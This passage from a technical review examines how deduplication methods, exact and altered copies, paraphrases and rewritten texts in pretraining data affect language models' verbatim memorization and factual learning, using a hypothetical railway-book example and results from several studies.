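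Their own method weights documents by cluster size, based on the share of documents of each size that the quality filters rejected. In French, rejection was highest for documents with no copies and for those with the most. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of ten, sizes with an above-average rate got a weight of one, and the rest fell in between. Models trained on the reweighted text generally scored higher. The Olmo 3 team knew that duplicate counts carried this information but chose to discard it. They removed duplicates as thoroughly as they could, then repeated documents that a separate quality classifier had rated highly.

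Weighting by copies can favour one side of a dispute. Suppose an agency sends its review of the railway book to 50 newspapers, which print it almost unchanged. MinHash would reduce the reprints to one copy, and the weights of Tang and colleagues would raise that to five. The 20 independently written texts on farm machinery, which nobody reprinted, would appear once each. Differently worded reviews of the book would also appear once each, since neither MinHash nor the weighting would connect them.

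### Comparing meaning instead of words

To find texts that say the same thing in different words, a program has to compare meanings. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, describe the best-known way to do this. The method has four steps:

1. A trained model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. The program sorts the embeddings into clusters, 11,000 of them in the tests on C4.
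3. Within each cluster, it computes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.
4. If a pair scores above a chosen threshold, the program treats the two documents as duplicates. It keeps one document from each group of duplicates and drops the rest.

Clustering makes the job practical by reducing computation, because the program compares only documents in the same cluster. NVIDIA's current software for preparing training data includes the same procedure, so any developer with the necessary hardware can use it.

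SemDeDup can remove a lot of text without lowering a model's scores. In tests with small language models, training on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept worked as well as training on the 96% that a MinHash-based method kept. But those scores measure how well a model predicts text in general. They don't show whether the deleted documents were copies, restatements or independent accounts.

The difficulty is in setting the similarity threshold. Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, from semantically redundant data, such as photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks, which have no common origin. The program uses only a similarity score, so it can't distinguish items that share an origin from items that are merely alike. At a strict threshold on C4, it found mostly templated text in which a name or a place had changed.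 At a looser one, it also deleted different advertisements for Nike shoes. Abbas and colleagues set the threshold by hand to reach the dataset size they wanted, which is a sensible way to control training costs but doesn't take into account where the texts came from.

A strict threshold would miss most reviews of the railway book, since they are not duplicates of it even in meaning. Two reviews that cover different facts would probably have similar embeddings, but not as similar as those of two pages made from one template.

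A threshold loose enough to catch the reviews would also catch texts that aren't based on the book. An economist's study of the same towns and the local reports on farm machinery would share much of the book's vocabulary, place names and dates. If the program grouped the 20 independent reports together and kept only one, it would discard real evidence for that explanation, because each reporter had gone to see firsthand.

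Embedding-based deduplication could also treat a claim and its rebuttal as duplicates. An article arguing that the branch line closures emptied the inland towns and a reply arguing that they did not would share almost everything except the conclusion. If the reply were removed, the article would remain without its rebuttal. Abbas and colleagues did not test such pairs, so it is unclear how often this would happen at a given similarity threshold. The risk also depends on the embedding model, since some may distinguish agreement from disagreement better than others.

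These methods can remove most of a corpus on a single subject. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text about manufacturing. Its developers ran MinHash and then SemDeDup, which together deleted about 80% of the documents. Some of those were certainly copies. But independent texts about the same industry are bound to be more similar than those in a general corpus, so some of them were probably deleted too.

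Better calibration would help only up to a point. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often pairs of programming exercises with a given cosine similarity were duplicates. Below about 0.35, fewer than 1% were. The rate rose almost steadily with similarity, and they suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical cut-off, though they call the score an imperfect guide. These figures apply to one embedding model and to programming exercises, which have a fairly clear test of equivalence. For essays on rural decline, a researcher would first have to decide whether "duplicate" meant the same conclusion, the same evidence or the same source.

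Many texts with similar meanings remain after ordinary deduplication. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for 192 million documents from an already deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier had rated as educational. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. Neighbours get closer as any collection grows, and up to about a million documents they did so at a predictable rate. Beyond about 10 million, they got closer much faster than predicted. In an entirely synthetic corpus, this faster change began at about a tenth of that size.

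These measurements don't separate restatements from independent texts, but they suggest that a developer who doubles the amount of web text, or adds a large volume of AI rewrites, will more than double the number of documents that say nearly the same thing as another document. Word matching will leave most of these documents in place.

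## What repeated wording does: verbatim memorization

Deduplication leaves some repetition in the training data. The best-studied effect of that repetition is verbatim memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. For example, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) notes that some commercial models can recall much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few tokens of its first chapter.

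### Early findings

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on deduplicated text recited their training data much less often. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that memorization in GPT-Neo, a family of openly released models, rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the prompt (summarized in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, 2026). Kandpal and colleagues (2022) showed that a model's chance of generating a passage grows much faster than the number of copies.

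Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating a small part of the training data also made their models worse at predicting new text. A moderate number of repeats did more damage than a few or very many.

Carlini and colleagues worked with copies already in The Pile, so they could not control how often each passage appeared. Counting exact copies can also miss a lot of repetition. In 2024, Shilov and colleagues found that a tenth of the repeated sequences in The Pile had as many slightly altered copies as exact ones, so the model had trained on those passages about twice as often as a count of exact copies would show.

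### How researchers measure it

The direct test for verbatim memorization is to give a model the start of a training passage and check how it continues. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) gives the model 32 tokens and has it always pick the most probable next token. It counts the passage as memorized if the model's next 32 tokens all match the original.

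A match doesn't prove that the model memorized that particular passage. Many software licences are nearly identical, so a model that has learned the standard wording can complete one it never trained on. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study training, notes that passages a model seems to have memorized after one exposure are often templates or common patterns.

A control model helps separate memorization from good guessing. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 completed 1.6% of the Python functions in one collection nearly word for word, and the control model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by Olmo 3 but not by the control, so less than a third of the apparent memorization came from training on those functions.

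Membership inference is a more sensitive test, because the model doesn't have to reproduce any text. Researchers plant some passages in the training data and hold back similar ones. After training, they compute the model's loss on every passage and check whether the planted ones have lower losses. They usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen held-back one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

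### How many copies it takes

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted passages this way while training models from scratch, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of DCLM. The researchers first removed any documents that matched their planted texts, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the number of copies was random, they could attribute differences in memorization to repetition rather than to some texts being easier to predict.

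For passages from little-read books, the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens gave these results:

| Copies in training | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

This test could detect almost no trace of a single copy, but it was nearly certain to detect 64 copies. If all 50 newspaper reprints of the agency's review of the railway book survived deduplication, a model like this one would probably retain some memory of the review's wording.

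The number of copies needed for memorization depends on the model's size and how much text it trains on. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion, and in the smaller model than in the larger one. Current commercial models are larger, which should strengthen memorization, but they also train on far more text, which should weaken it, so the figures don't transfer directly.

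Memorization also depends on when in training the model sees a text. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they planted texts only in the last quarter, more of them could be extracted than when they were spread throughout training. Text that developers repeat during midtraining may therefore be memorized more strongly than the same text repeated early in pretraining, though their Hubble experiments didn't include midtraining.

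Results also depend on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage clearly affected the loss, but the test for exact reproduction showed no effect until 16 copies. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports that large models can memorize a random sequence in one exposure, and that practice at memorizing such sequences makes new ones easier to memorize. Memorizing ordinary prose is a different task, and *Position* describes controlled experiments from 2024 in which verbatim memorization required substantial repetition.

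### What exact copies cost

Planted texts made up at most 0.08% of the tokens in Hubble, and the models' general performance did not suffer. Larger amounts of repetition do harm performance. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* updates the work of Hernandez and colleagues by measuring the damage as wasted computation. The researchers kept repeated text at a tenth of the tokens and varied whether it consisted of many documents repeated a few times or a few documents repeated many times.

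The worst case lay in between. For a model with 34 million parameters, it was about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool. For one with 344 million, it was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. In these worst cases, repetition wasted about 19% of the smaller model's computation and a third of the larger model's. The formula the researchers fitted to these results would put the worst case for an 8-billion-parameter model at about seven repeats. They caution against using it for exact predictions about very large models, but the trend suggests that it takes fewer repeats to harm a larger model.

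A simple regression model offers a possible explanation. Its learner predicts a number from only some of the relevant variables, so each training example contains a quirk that the learner can't account for. The quirks of r independent examples partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to r. Copies of one example share the same quirk, so the variance grows in proportion to r². The quirks of ten independent examples therefore add up to about three times the typical size of one quirk, while those of ten copies add up to ten times its size.

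Repeated text damages a language model most when the repeated pool is large enough to be hard to memorize and each example is copied often enough for its quirks to influence the model. The model can memorize a tiny pool with little effect on its other predictions.

This shows precisely how copies can have more influence than their evidence warrants, but it applies to identical examples in a simple statistical model. Two reviewers of the railway book share its framing but have their own quirks, so their texts would fall somewhere between copies and independent examples.

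### Altered copies and mosaic memory

Most of the studies above count only exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, asked how much a copy contributes to memorization when some of its words have changed. Their main experiment works as follows:

1. A language model writes 200 reference passages of 100 tokens each. The researchers choose at random which ones to plant, and hold back the rest for comparison.
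2. For each planted passage, they make nine altered copies, for example by replacing ten tokens with other plausible ones.
3. They insert the original and its nine altered copies at random places in a book. The full set of 100 public-domain books has 8.8 million tokens.
4. They continue training an existing model, usually the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, on one pass through the books.
5. They compare the trained model's loss on each reference passage with that of a separate model, and use the ratio to calculate an AUC.
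6. They repeat the training with one exact copy of each passage, then two, and so on, to find how many exact copies would give the same AUC as the altered ones.

If the original and its nine altered copies have the same effect as ν exact copies, each altered copy has a value of:

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

The formula subtracts one because the original is always present. A ρ of 1 means an altered copy contributes as much as an exact one, and a ρ of 0 means it contributes nothing. In one run with ten tokens replaced, the ten texts had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60. The table gives averages over five runs for GPT-Neo.

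| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ten exact copies) | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 (only the original remains) | 0.61 | 0 |

A copy with 5% of its tokens changed contributes about 0.8 times as much to verbatim memorization as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens changed still has some effect. Results were similar for three other models.

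The AUC alone makes altered copies look even closer to exact ones. In the 2024 version of the study, which used a different model, replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, while a single copy gave 0.59. But the AUC rises slowly once there are several copies, so a small drop can equal the effect of removing several of them. The measure ρ corrects for this.

Much of the effect also remained when the researchers cut a passage into 20-token pieces and put ten random tokens between them (ρ = 0.70). Scattering the same pieces separately through the books gave a ρ of only 0.48, so the model had learned some of the connections between pieces despite the interruptions. Changing the order weakened the effect more than inserting tokens did. Shuffling that reversed the relative order of just 10% of token pairs reduced ρ to about 0.53.

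The AUC can be high even when the model can recite few of the passages. After GPT-Neo was trained on ten exact copies of each of the 100 planted passages, the AUC was 0.96, but the model could complete only four passages exactly from their first 50 tokens. Altered copies brought the model's continuations closer to the original, so they affect recitation as well as detection.

### Altered copies in a real corpus

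To see how common such copies are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, whose developers had already removed duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times, searched 5% of the corpus for variants, and scaled up the result. They measured the difference between two sequences by how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

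An average sequence had about 4,000 additional variants within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing exact matches of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 variants within 20 edits. When the researchers trained GPT-Neo on real variants from the corpus, ρ was 0.71 for those within ten edits and 0.32 for those 41 to 50 edits away.

The researchers chose these sequences because they were highly repeated, and didn't expect a random sequence to have many variants. Their examples include software licences, book excerpts and Wikipedia articles that describe French communes using one template. The search therefore shows that altered copies can greatly outnumber exact ones, but it is little evidence of how often writers restate an argument.

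### Shared words or shared meaning

Altered copies usually resemble the original in both wording and meaning. To separate the two, the researchers replaced ten tokens in each copy with either plausible alternatives or random tokens that disrupted the meaning. Plausible replacements gave a ρ of 0.65, and random ones gave 0.54. Preserving the meaning helped, but making fifteen plausible replacements instead of ten lowered ρ to 0.52. The 2024 version of the study had suggested that coherent meaning improves memorization, and the new measurements confirm a small effect.

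The researchers then had three language models paraphrase the passages. The next table compares the paraphrases with copies with random replacements. The middle columns show the average number of tokens and four-token sequences each version shared with the original.

| How the copy was made | Shared tokens | Shared four-token sequences | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random replacements | 93 | 53 | 0.43 |
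| 20 random replacements | 90 | 42 | 0.34 |
| 25 random replacements | 88 | 33 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |

Paraphrases that reused more of the original wording contributed more to memorization. A copy with 15 random tokens, which a reader would find hard to follow, contributed more than any paraphrase. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mainly on shared tokens and that shared meaning plays at most a limited role.

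Shared meaning may also have some effect. In the table, GPT-4o's paraphrases shared slightly less wording with the originals than the copies with 25 random replacements did, yet they had a slightly higher ρ. The researchers also note that they continued training fairly small existing models, so the balance between wording and meaning might differ in a large model trained from scratch.

Imperial College London announced the study in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), which states that "partially modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That is true of text with a few tokens changed, but not of the paraphrases. A model that learned about the study only from this derivative text could learn a broader claim than the experiments support.

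Hubble tested the hypothesis that models memorize passages from popular books better because other documents in the training data are more likely to discuss those books. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one showed only a slight advantage for popular books. This suggests that discussion of a book does little to help a model remember its exact words, although Hubble measured popularity by downloads and did not count the discussions.

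Most of the 199 texts derived from the railway book would therefore add almost nothing to a model's ability to recite it, because retelling the book's argument repeats too little of its wording. Reviews that quote the same paragraph could help the model memorize that paragraph.

### Why this doesn't settle the question of belief

The reviews could still influence what a model believes. The mosaic experiments measured how familiar a model was with one exact passage, not whether it had learned the passage's claims. Suppose the planted sentence was "The trains stopped in 1964, and the towns began to empty", and the model also trained on "Townspeople started to leave once rail service ended in 1964". The second sentence could teach the model the date and the consequence. It might therefore make "1964" more probable in the original sentence, but it would do little to raise the probability of "began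 to empty", because it expresses that idea in other words. The loss averages over all the tokens, so a model could learn the content and still show little memory of the wording.

Hubble gives an example of a model learning facts without repeated wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of artificial biographies instead of identical copies. At high repeat counts, the larger paraphrase-trained model was better than its counterpart trained on identical copies at supplying personal details when given only a name.

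Conversely, memorized wording may not help a model answer a question in another form. WinoGrande tests commonsense reasoning using sentences with a missing word. When Wei and colleagues planted its questions in multiple-choice form and then tested the models with fill-in-the-blank versions, more copies could even lower accuracy.

A model might also recite a text without adopting its view. It could complete the first page of the railway book and still name farm machinery when a user asks why the towns emptied. Another model might blame the railway closures without being able to quote a sentence from any book about them. A model is more likely to learn both wording and viewpoint from scripted news, where many outlets repeat the same phrases. A developer who tested only for recitation would probably find no trace of ordinary reviews, even if they had changed the model's answers.

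## How rewording teaches a model the content

A model that can recite a sentence can't always use the information in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe a model that has memorized a biography of Abraham Lincoln. It can complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the town, but it may fail when asked which city Lincoln came from.

Answering a direct question about a fact is also easier than reasoning from it. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The models were then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grader accepted any answer that stated the fact, while a strict one required the right conclusion. After training that repeated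 each fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact but not apply it. Training on 24 varied examples per fact cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Some of those examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which might have made the test easier. But 24 differently worded prompts that only asked for the fact also cut the gap, from 27.4 points to 5.4.

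### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is earlier and used small models, but it shows most clearly how varied text helps. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They trained a model from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of them. They tested it by asking the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also trained on. The table gives average accuracy for a model with 124 million parameters.

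| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled in five ways | 70 |
| Five in different words, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

The model trained on one biography per person could predict the biographies almost perfectly, so it had memorized them. But it answered few questions correctly, and most of those were about birth dates, which always came straight after the name. More repetition didn't help, even for a model more than five times as large that trained on each biography 1,350 times.

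To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding combination of birth date, city and university rather than to the person. When the model had been trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified nearly all six facts before the text had stated any of them. Questions contain only the person's name, so only the second model had stored the facts in a form it could use to answer them.

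Reviewers of the railway book would change the order of its points as well as the wording. One might open with the boarded-up high street and another with the cost of relaying track. That variety could help a model connect the towns' decline directly with the railway closures, rather than with whatever text comes before the explanation in the book.

Part of this benefit extends to facts that the model never saw reworded. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy trained on plain statements, and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then trained on identical plain statements about new countries. When the researchers asked for the new capitals with a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a form that neither copy had trained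 on, the first copy was never right and the second was right 97.7% of the time. Both had learned the new capitals, since both could complete the original statements almost perfectly.

The second copy had learned how to retrieve a fact before it learned the facts. Practice with currencies instead of capitals worked nearly as well (90.0%), and even practice with the wrong capitals gave 63.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found that varied biographies of some people made facts about others easier to extract. Models in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) first learned facts by rote and could then use them after fine-tuning on a small set of meaningful prompts.

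A large web corpus gives a model plenty of this practice. A rarely discussed fact about farm machinery may therefore be easier to retrieve than the biographies suggest, even if nobody has reworded it, and this limits the advantage a widely reviewed book gets from its reviews.

### Exact repeats and paraphrases during pretraining

Another earlier experiment seems to contradict the results from the biographies. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, ten times each at intervals of 100 training steps. They repeated some passages word for word and used a new paraphrase of the others each time. They then measured the probability the model gave to the right ending of three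 kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that combined information from several sentences.

Each encounter with a passage raised these probabilities, which then fell as the model trained on other text. Exact repeats initially raised them more than paraphrases did for all three kinds of sentence. But models generally forgot the repeated passages faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had produced similar gains.

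Chang and colleagues infer that a fact has to come up again before the model forgets the last encounter. Otherwise the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This could favour a widely discussed book. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 200 evenly spread texts on the railway explanation would come up about every 75 billion tokens, and 20 texts on farm machinery about every 750 billion. If the model lost its gains after 300 billion tokens, it would build up the railway explanation but forget the one about farm machinery before the next text came up. The 300 billion figure is made up for illustration, and the real limit probably varies with the model and the fact.

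### Blogs, textbooks, and questions and answers

Both experiments used simple facts and compared exact copies with rewordings. Much of the writing about an influential work also explains it to a new audience or answers questions about it. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a test of such texts, which they call auxiliary views because each one reworks a document in another genre.

They collected 36 documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. All were newer than the training data of OLMo-2, the family of open models in the main experiments, and a search of that data found no trace of them. Language models then wrote paraphrases of each document and rewrote it as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers in the style of the website Stack Exchange.

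The experiment compared four kinds of training text:

- the original documents only
- the originals and nine paraphrases of each
- the originals, the nine paraphrases and the auxiliary views
- the auxiliary views only

Every model trained on the same number of tokens about the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, so adding auxiliary views meant repeating the originals fewer times. A model given only the originals trained on each document nearly 200 times.

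The tests had factual questions, based on single sentences in the originals, and inference questions, which required the model to work out something the document didn't state. For the railway book, a factual question might be when the trains stopped. An inference question might be whether the school began to lose pupils before or after the trains stopped, if the book gave the two dates in different chapters.

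The most relevant results come from a setting close to real pretraining, in which the researchers resumed training a 7-billion-parameter model from a late checkpoint with its original data stream and settings. The first two columns of results show the share of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. The last column shows the average log-probability of the exact missing phrase in sentences based on the originals, and closer to zero is better.

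| Training text | Factual questions | Inference questions | Exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these texts | 0.343 | 0.413 | −16.30 |
| Originals | 0.372 | 0.421 | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 0.403 | 0.492 | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 0.423 | 0.509 | −11.99 |

There were 322 inference questions, so the difference between originals and paraphrases is about one question. Training on the originals for nearly 200 passes added only two or three correct answers compared with not training on them, while training on auxiliary views alone added about 30.

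The model trained only on auxiliary views also did best on the factual questions, although it had never trained on the sentences the questions were based on. It was worse at supplying the exact phrases, giving them a typical probability about seven times lower than the model trained on the originals did. This is the clearest sign so far that a model can learn a text's content without learning its wording equally well.

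### Could something else explain the gain?

To check whether the auxiliary views gave away the answers to their sentence-completion tests, Lee and colleagues counted the answer phrases in the views and in the originals. Thirty-three percent of the answer phrases for the factual tests appeared in the auxiliary views, compared with 70% in the originals. The answer phrases for the inference tests were also slightly less frequent in the auxiliary views.

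When the researchers removed the extra repetition, which might have harmed the model trained on the originals, auxiliary views alone still did best on inference, scoring 0.465 against 0.421 for the originals and 0.415 with paraphrases. Textbook chapters alone did about as well as questions and answers alone, so the gain did not depend on the question-and-answer format, which might simply have taught the model how to take a test.

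The quality of the writing model mattered little. The researchers had eleven configurations of different language models write the auxiliary views. Factual accuracy after training ranged from 0.385 to 0.405, compared with 0.377 for paraphrases, and had no clear relation to the writing model's size or knowledge of the field. The model that knew the least about the field produced the most effective texts. Accuracy did tend to be higher when the writing model produced more text.

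If this also holds for human writers, a columnist who knows nothing about railways could teach a model the book's argument about as well as a historian could, even though the historian's review would be better evidence that the argument is right.

Model size mattered more. Auxiliary views gave a 1-billion-parameter model little advantage. The benefit appeared at 7 billion parameters and increased with model size up to 32 billion, the largest in the study. In five models from other families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, adding auxiliary views to paraphrases raised inference accuracy by 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points. Commercial models are probably larger than any of these, so they may benefit more, but nobody has run this experiment on them.

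The pretraining-like run and the main experiments each lasted only 100 steps. By a rough calculation from the published settings, texts about the 36 documents made up a tenth of the training data in the pretraining-like run and about two fifths in the main experiments. In ordinary pretraining, even a famous book and its reviews would be a tiny fraction of the data, spread over a much longer period, with more time for the model to forget them. The results therefore show which kind of text teaches more when a model trains on it intensively, but not how large the difference would be after a full pretraining run.

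### When paraphrases help

Lee and colleagues also suggest that batch size explains the conflict between the two earlier experiments. A batch is the set of text chunks that a model processes before each update to its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 49,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues used 2,048 chunks of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million. A repeated document can dominate the update when the batch is small, but other text dilutes its effect when the batch is large.

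To test this, the researchers trained models on six of the documents with different batch sizes. In batches of 64 chunks, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on inference for about 20 exposures to the originals and then got sharply worse, but it kept improving for about 40 exposures to paraphrases. In batches of 256, the originals worked nearly as well as the paraphrases on inference. Paraphrases also improved factual recall in small batches for models of 7 billion parameters and above, but in batches of 256, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did slightly worse with paraphrases than with the originals. The pretraining-like run used batches of 1,024 and fits this pattern, since auxiliary views gave a consistent advantage but paraphrases did not.

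Paraphrases may help largely by preventing overfitting. *KItCAT* (2026) supports this view with a method that randomly corrupts some of the input tokens during training. A model trained on the original text with this corruption scored 26.84 on questions about a collection of company documents, compared with 22.35 for a model trained without it on nine times as much text, made by paraphrasing. Random corruption adds no new explanation of the content, so much of the benefit of paraphrasing may come from making the text harder to memorize.

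Batch size is probably only part of the answer, because the two earlier experiments also differed in what their models had trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had trained only on biographies, so they had no practice in retrieving a fact when a request was worded differently. Chang and colleagues' models had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that such training alone could make paraphrases less necessary.

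### How rearranging a text can teach more of it

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, also found that reworking a text teaches a model more than paraphrasing it. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how two or three of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens. Training on them raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22% when it answered questions about the texts without seeing them. Training on the original texts lowered accuracy, and training on paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph.

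Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more from a faithful rewrite, even though it adds no new facts, because it rearranges the source's content. Suppose one chapter of the railway book links the closures to the end of a weekly market, and another links the end of the market to the loss of the shops. A model trained on the book might learn both links but not connect the railway with the shops. A reviewer who writes that the closures led to the loss of the shops states that connection directly.

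Yang and colleagues describe this with a simplified mathematical model in which training teaches only the links that a text states outright. The share of all possible links that a language model knows after training on t new texts is approximately:

K(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the source states, and C is the further share that a reader could work out by combining them. These further links fall into groups, where μₖ is the proportion in group k and aₖ is the chance that a new text states any given link in that group. As t grows, the sum approaches zero and K levels off at p + C. In this model, new texts can teach far more of what follows from the source than the source does alone, but they can't teach anything beyond that, however many there are.

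For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about invented events in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Training on these documents improved scores on multiple-choice questions more than training on structured lists of the same details, even though the models memorized the lists. But the lists were much shorter, so training repeated them more often. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so some of the gain came from familiarity with the general style and content. Some of the gain from auxiliary views could also come from such familiarity.

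### From auxiliary views to real reviews

Reviews and explainers are more like auxiliary views than paraphrases, because their writers choose a new order, emphasis and audience. They may therefore teach a model a book's content better than further copies of the book would. If so, deduplication removes exact copies but unfortunately leaves most of the reworded texts, which may teach the model more.

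Lee and colleagues tested human-written web texts for only two of their documents. These texts also taught models more than paraphrases did, and the advantage again grew with model size, but the researchers call the result suggestive. Some kinds of derivative text may work better than others. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compared AI rewrites of web pages using general test scores, which don't measure knowledge of the pages themselves. Tutorials and question-and-answer lists raised scores more than Wikipedia-style paraphrases did, while summaries did slightly worse than the paraphrases.

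Real reviews also cover a book less fully than the auxiliary views covered their documents. In total, the auxiliary views were nearly eight times as long as the originals. If the 199 texts derived from the railway book averaged 800 words, they would total about 160,000 words, twice the length of an 80,000-word book, and most would discuss the same few points. They would probably teach a model the main argument much better than the details. That would favour the book's framing, since nearly every reviewer mentions the cause and the remedy.

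Lee and colleagues tested whether a model knew the documents' content, not whether it adopted a contested view. Many of their questions refer explicitly to the document, with phrases such as "according to the paper".

One example from Yang and colleagues comes closer to showing how a source's content can reach a user without its name. They trained a model on EntiGraph texts covering an article about American dentistry by the journalist David Plotz, then trained it to follow instructions. When they asked how dentistry in the United States had changed, without mentioning Plotz, the model's answer began with the growth of cosmetic dentistry, one of the article's points. But the researchers chose this single example as an illustration, and a model that had never trained on the article might have made the same point. The texts also gave the model no competing account of dentistry, whereas a model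 asked about the inland towns would have learned both the railway and the farm machinery explanations.

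## When different wordings push a model the same way

The experiments with auxiliary views tested what models knew after training. Kazdan and colleagues instead examined the training updates to see whether two texts with the same meaning change a model's parameters in the same direction. If so, the 200 texts on the railway explanation could reinforce one another even though they share few words.

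### Gradients of translations and altered copies

A text's gradient has one number for each model parameter, so Kazdan and colleagues could compare gradients by cosine similarity, the measure that SemDeDup applies to embeddings. If two gradients have a similarity of 0, a small training step on one text leaves the loss on the other almost unchanged.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took 1,000 texts from the deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and cut each to at most 2,000 tokens.
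2. They made six versions of each text. Three were machine translations into Chinese, French and German. The others were English copies in which they replaced about 5% of the characters, deleted about 5% of the words, or capitalized every other letter.
3. For a range of models, they measured the similarity between each text's gradient and the gradients of its six versions.
4. As a baseline, they did the same for random pairs of unrelated English texts.

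In the weaker models, several kinds of altered text produced gradients no closer to the original's than an unrelated English text did, and some produced gradients that were further away. These models' gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, the altered versions consistently produced gradients closer to the original's than unrelated texts did.

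The same change happened during training. The researchers calculated an AUC, which here is the chance that a text and its altered version have more similar gradients than two unrelated texts. It started near 0.5, the level expected from guessing, and rose as training went on. Larger models reached a given AUC in fewer steps. A French translation of a review of the railway book might therefore teach a weak model mainly about French, while a stronger model would also learn about the railway.

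Kazdan and colleagues conclude that texts with the same meaning increasingly act like exact duplicates as models improve. Their measurements support the trend but don't show that the two become equivalent, because the AUC would reach 1 even if translations had a similarity of only 0.2, as long as every unrelated pair scored lower.

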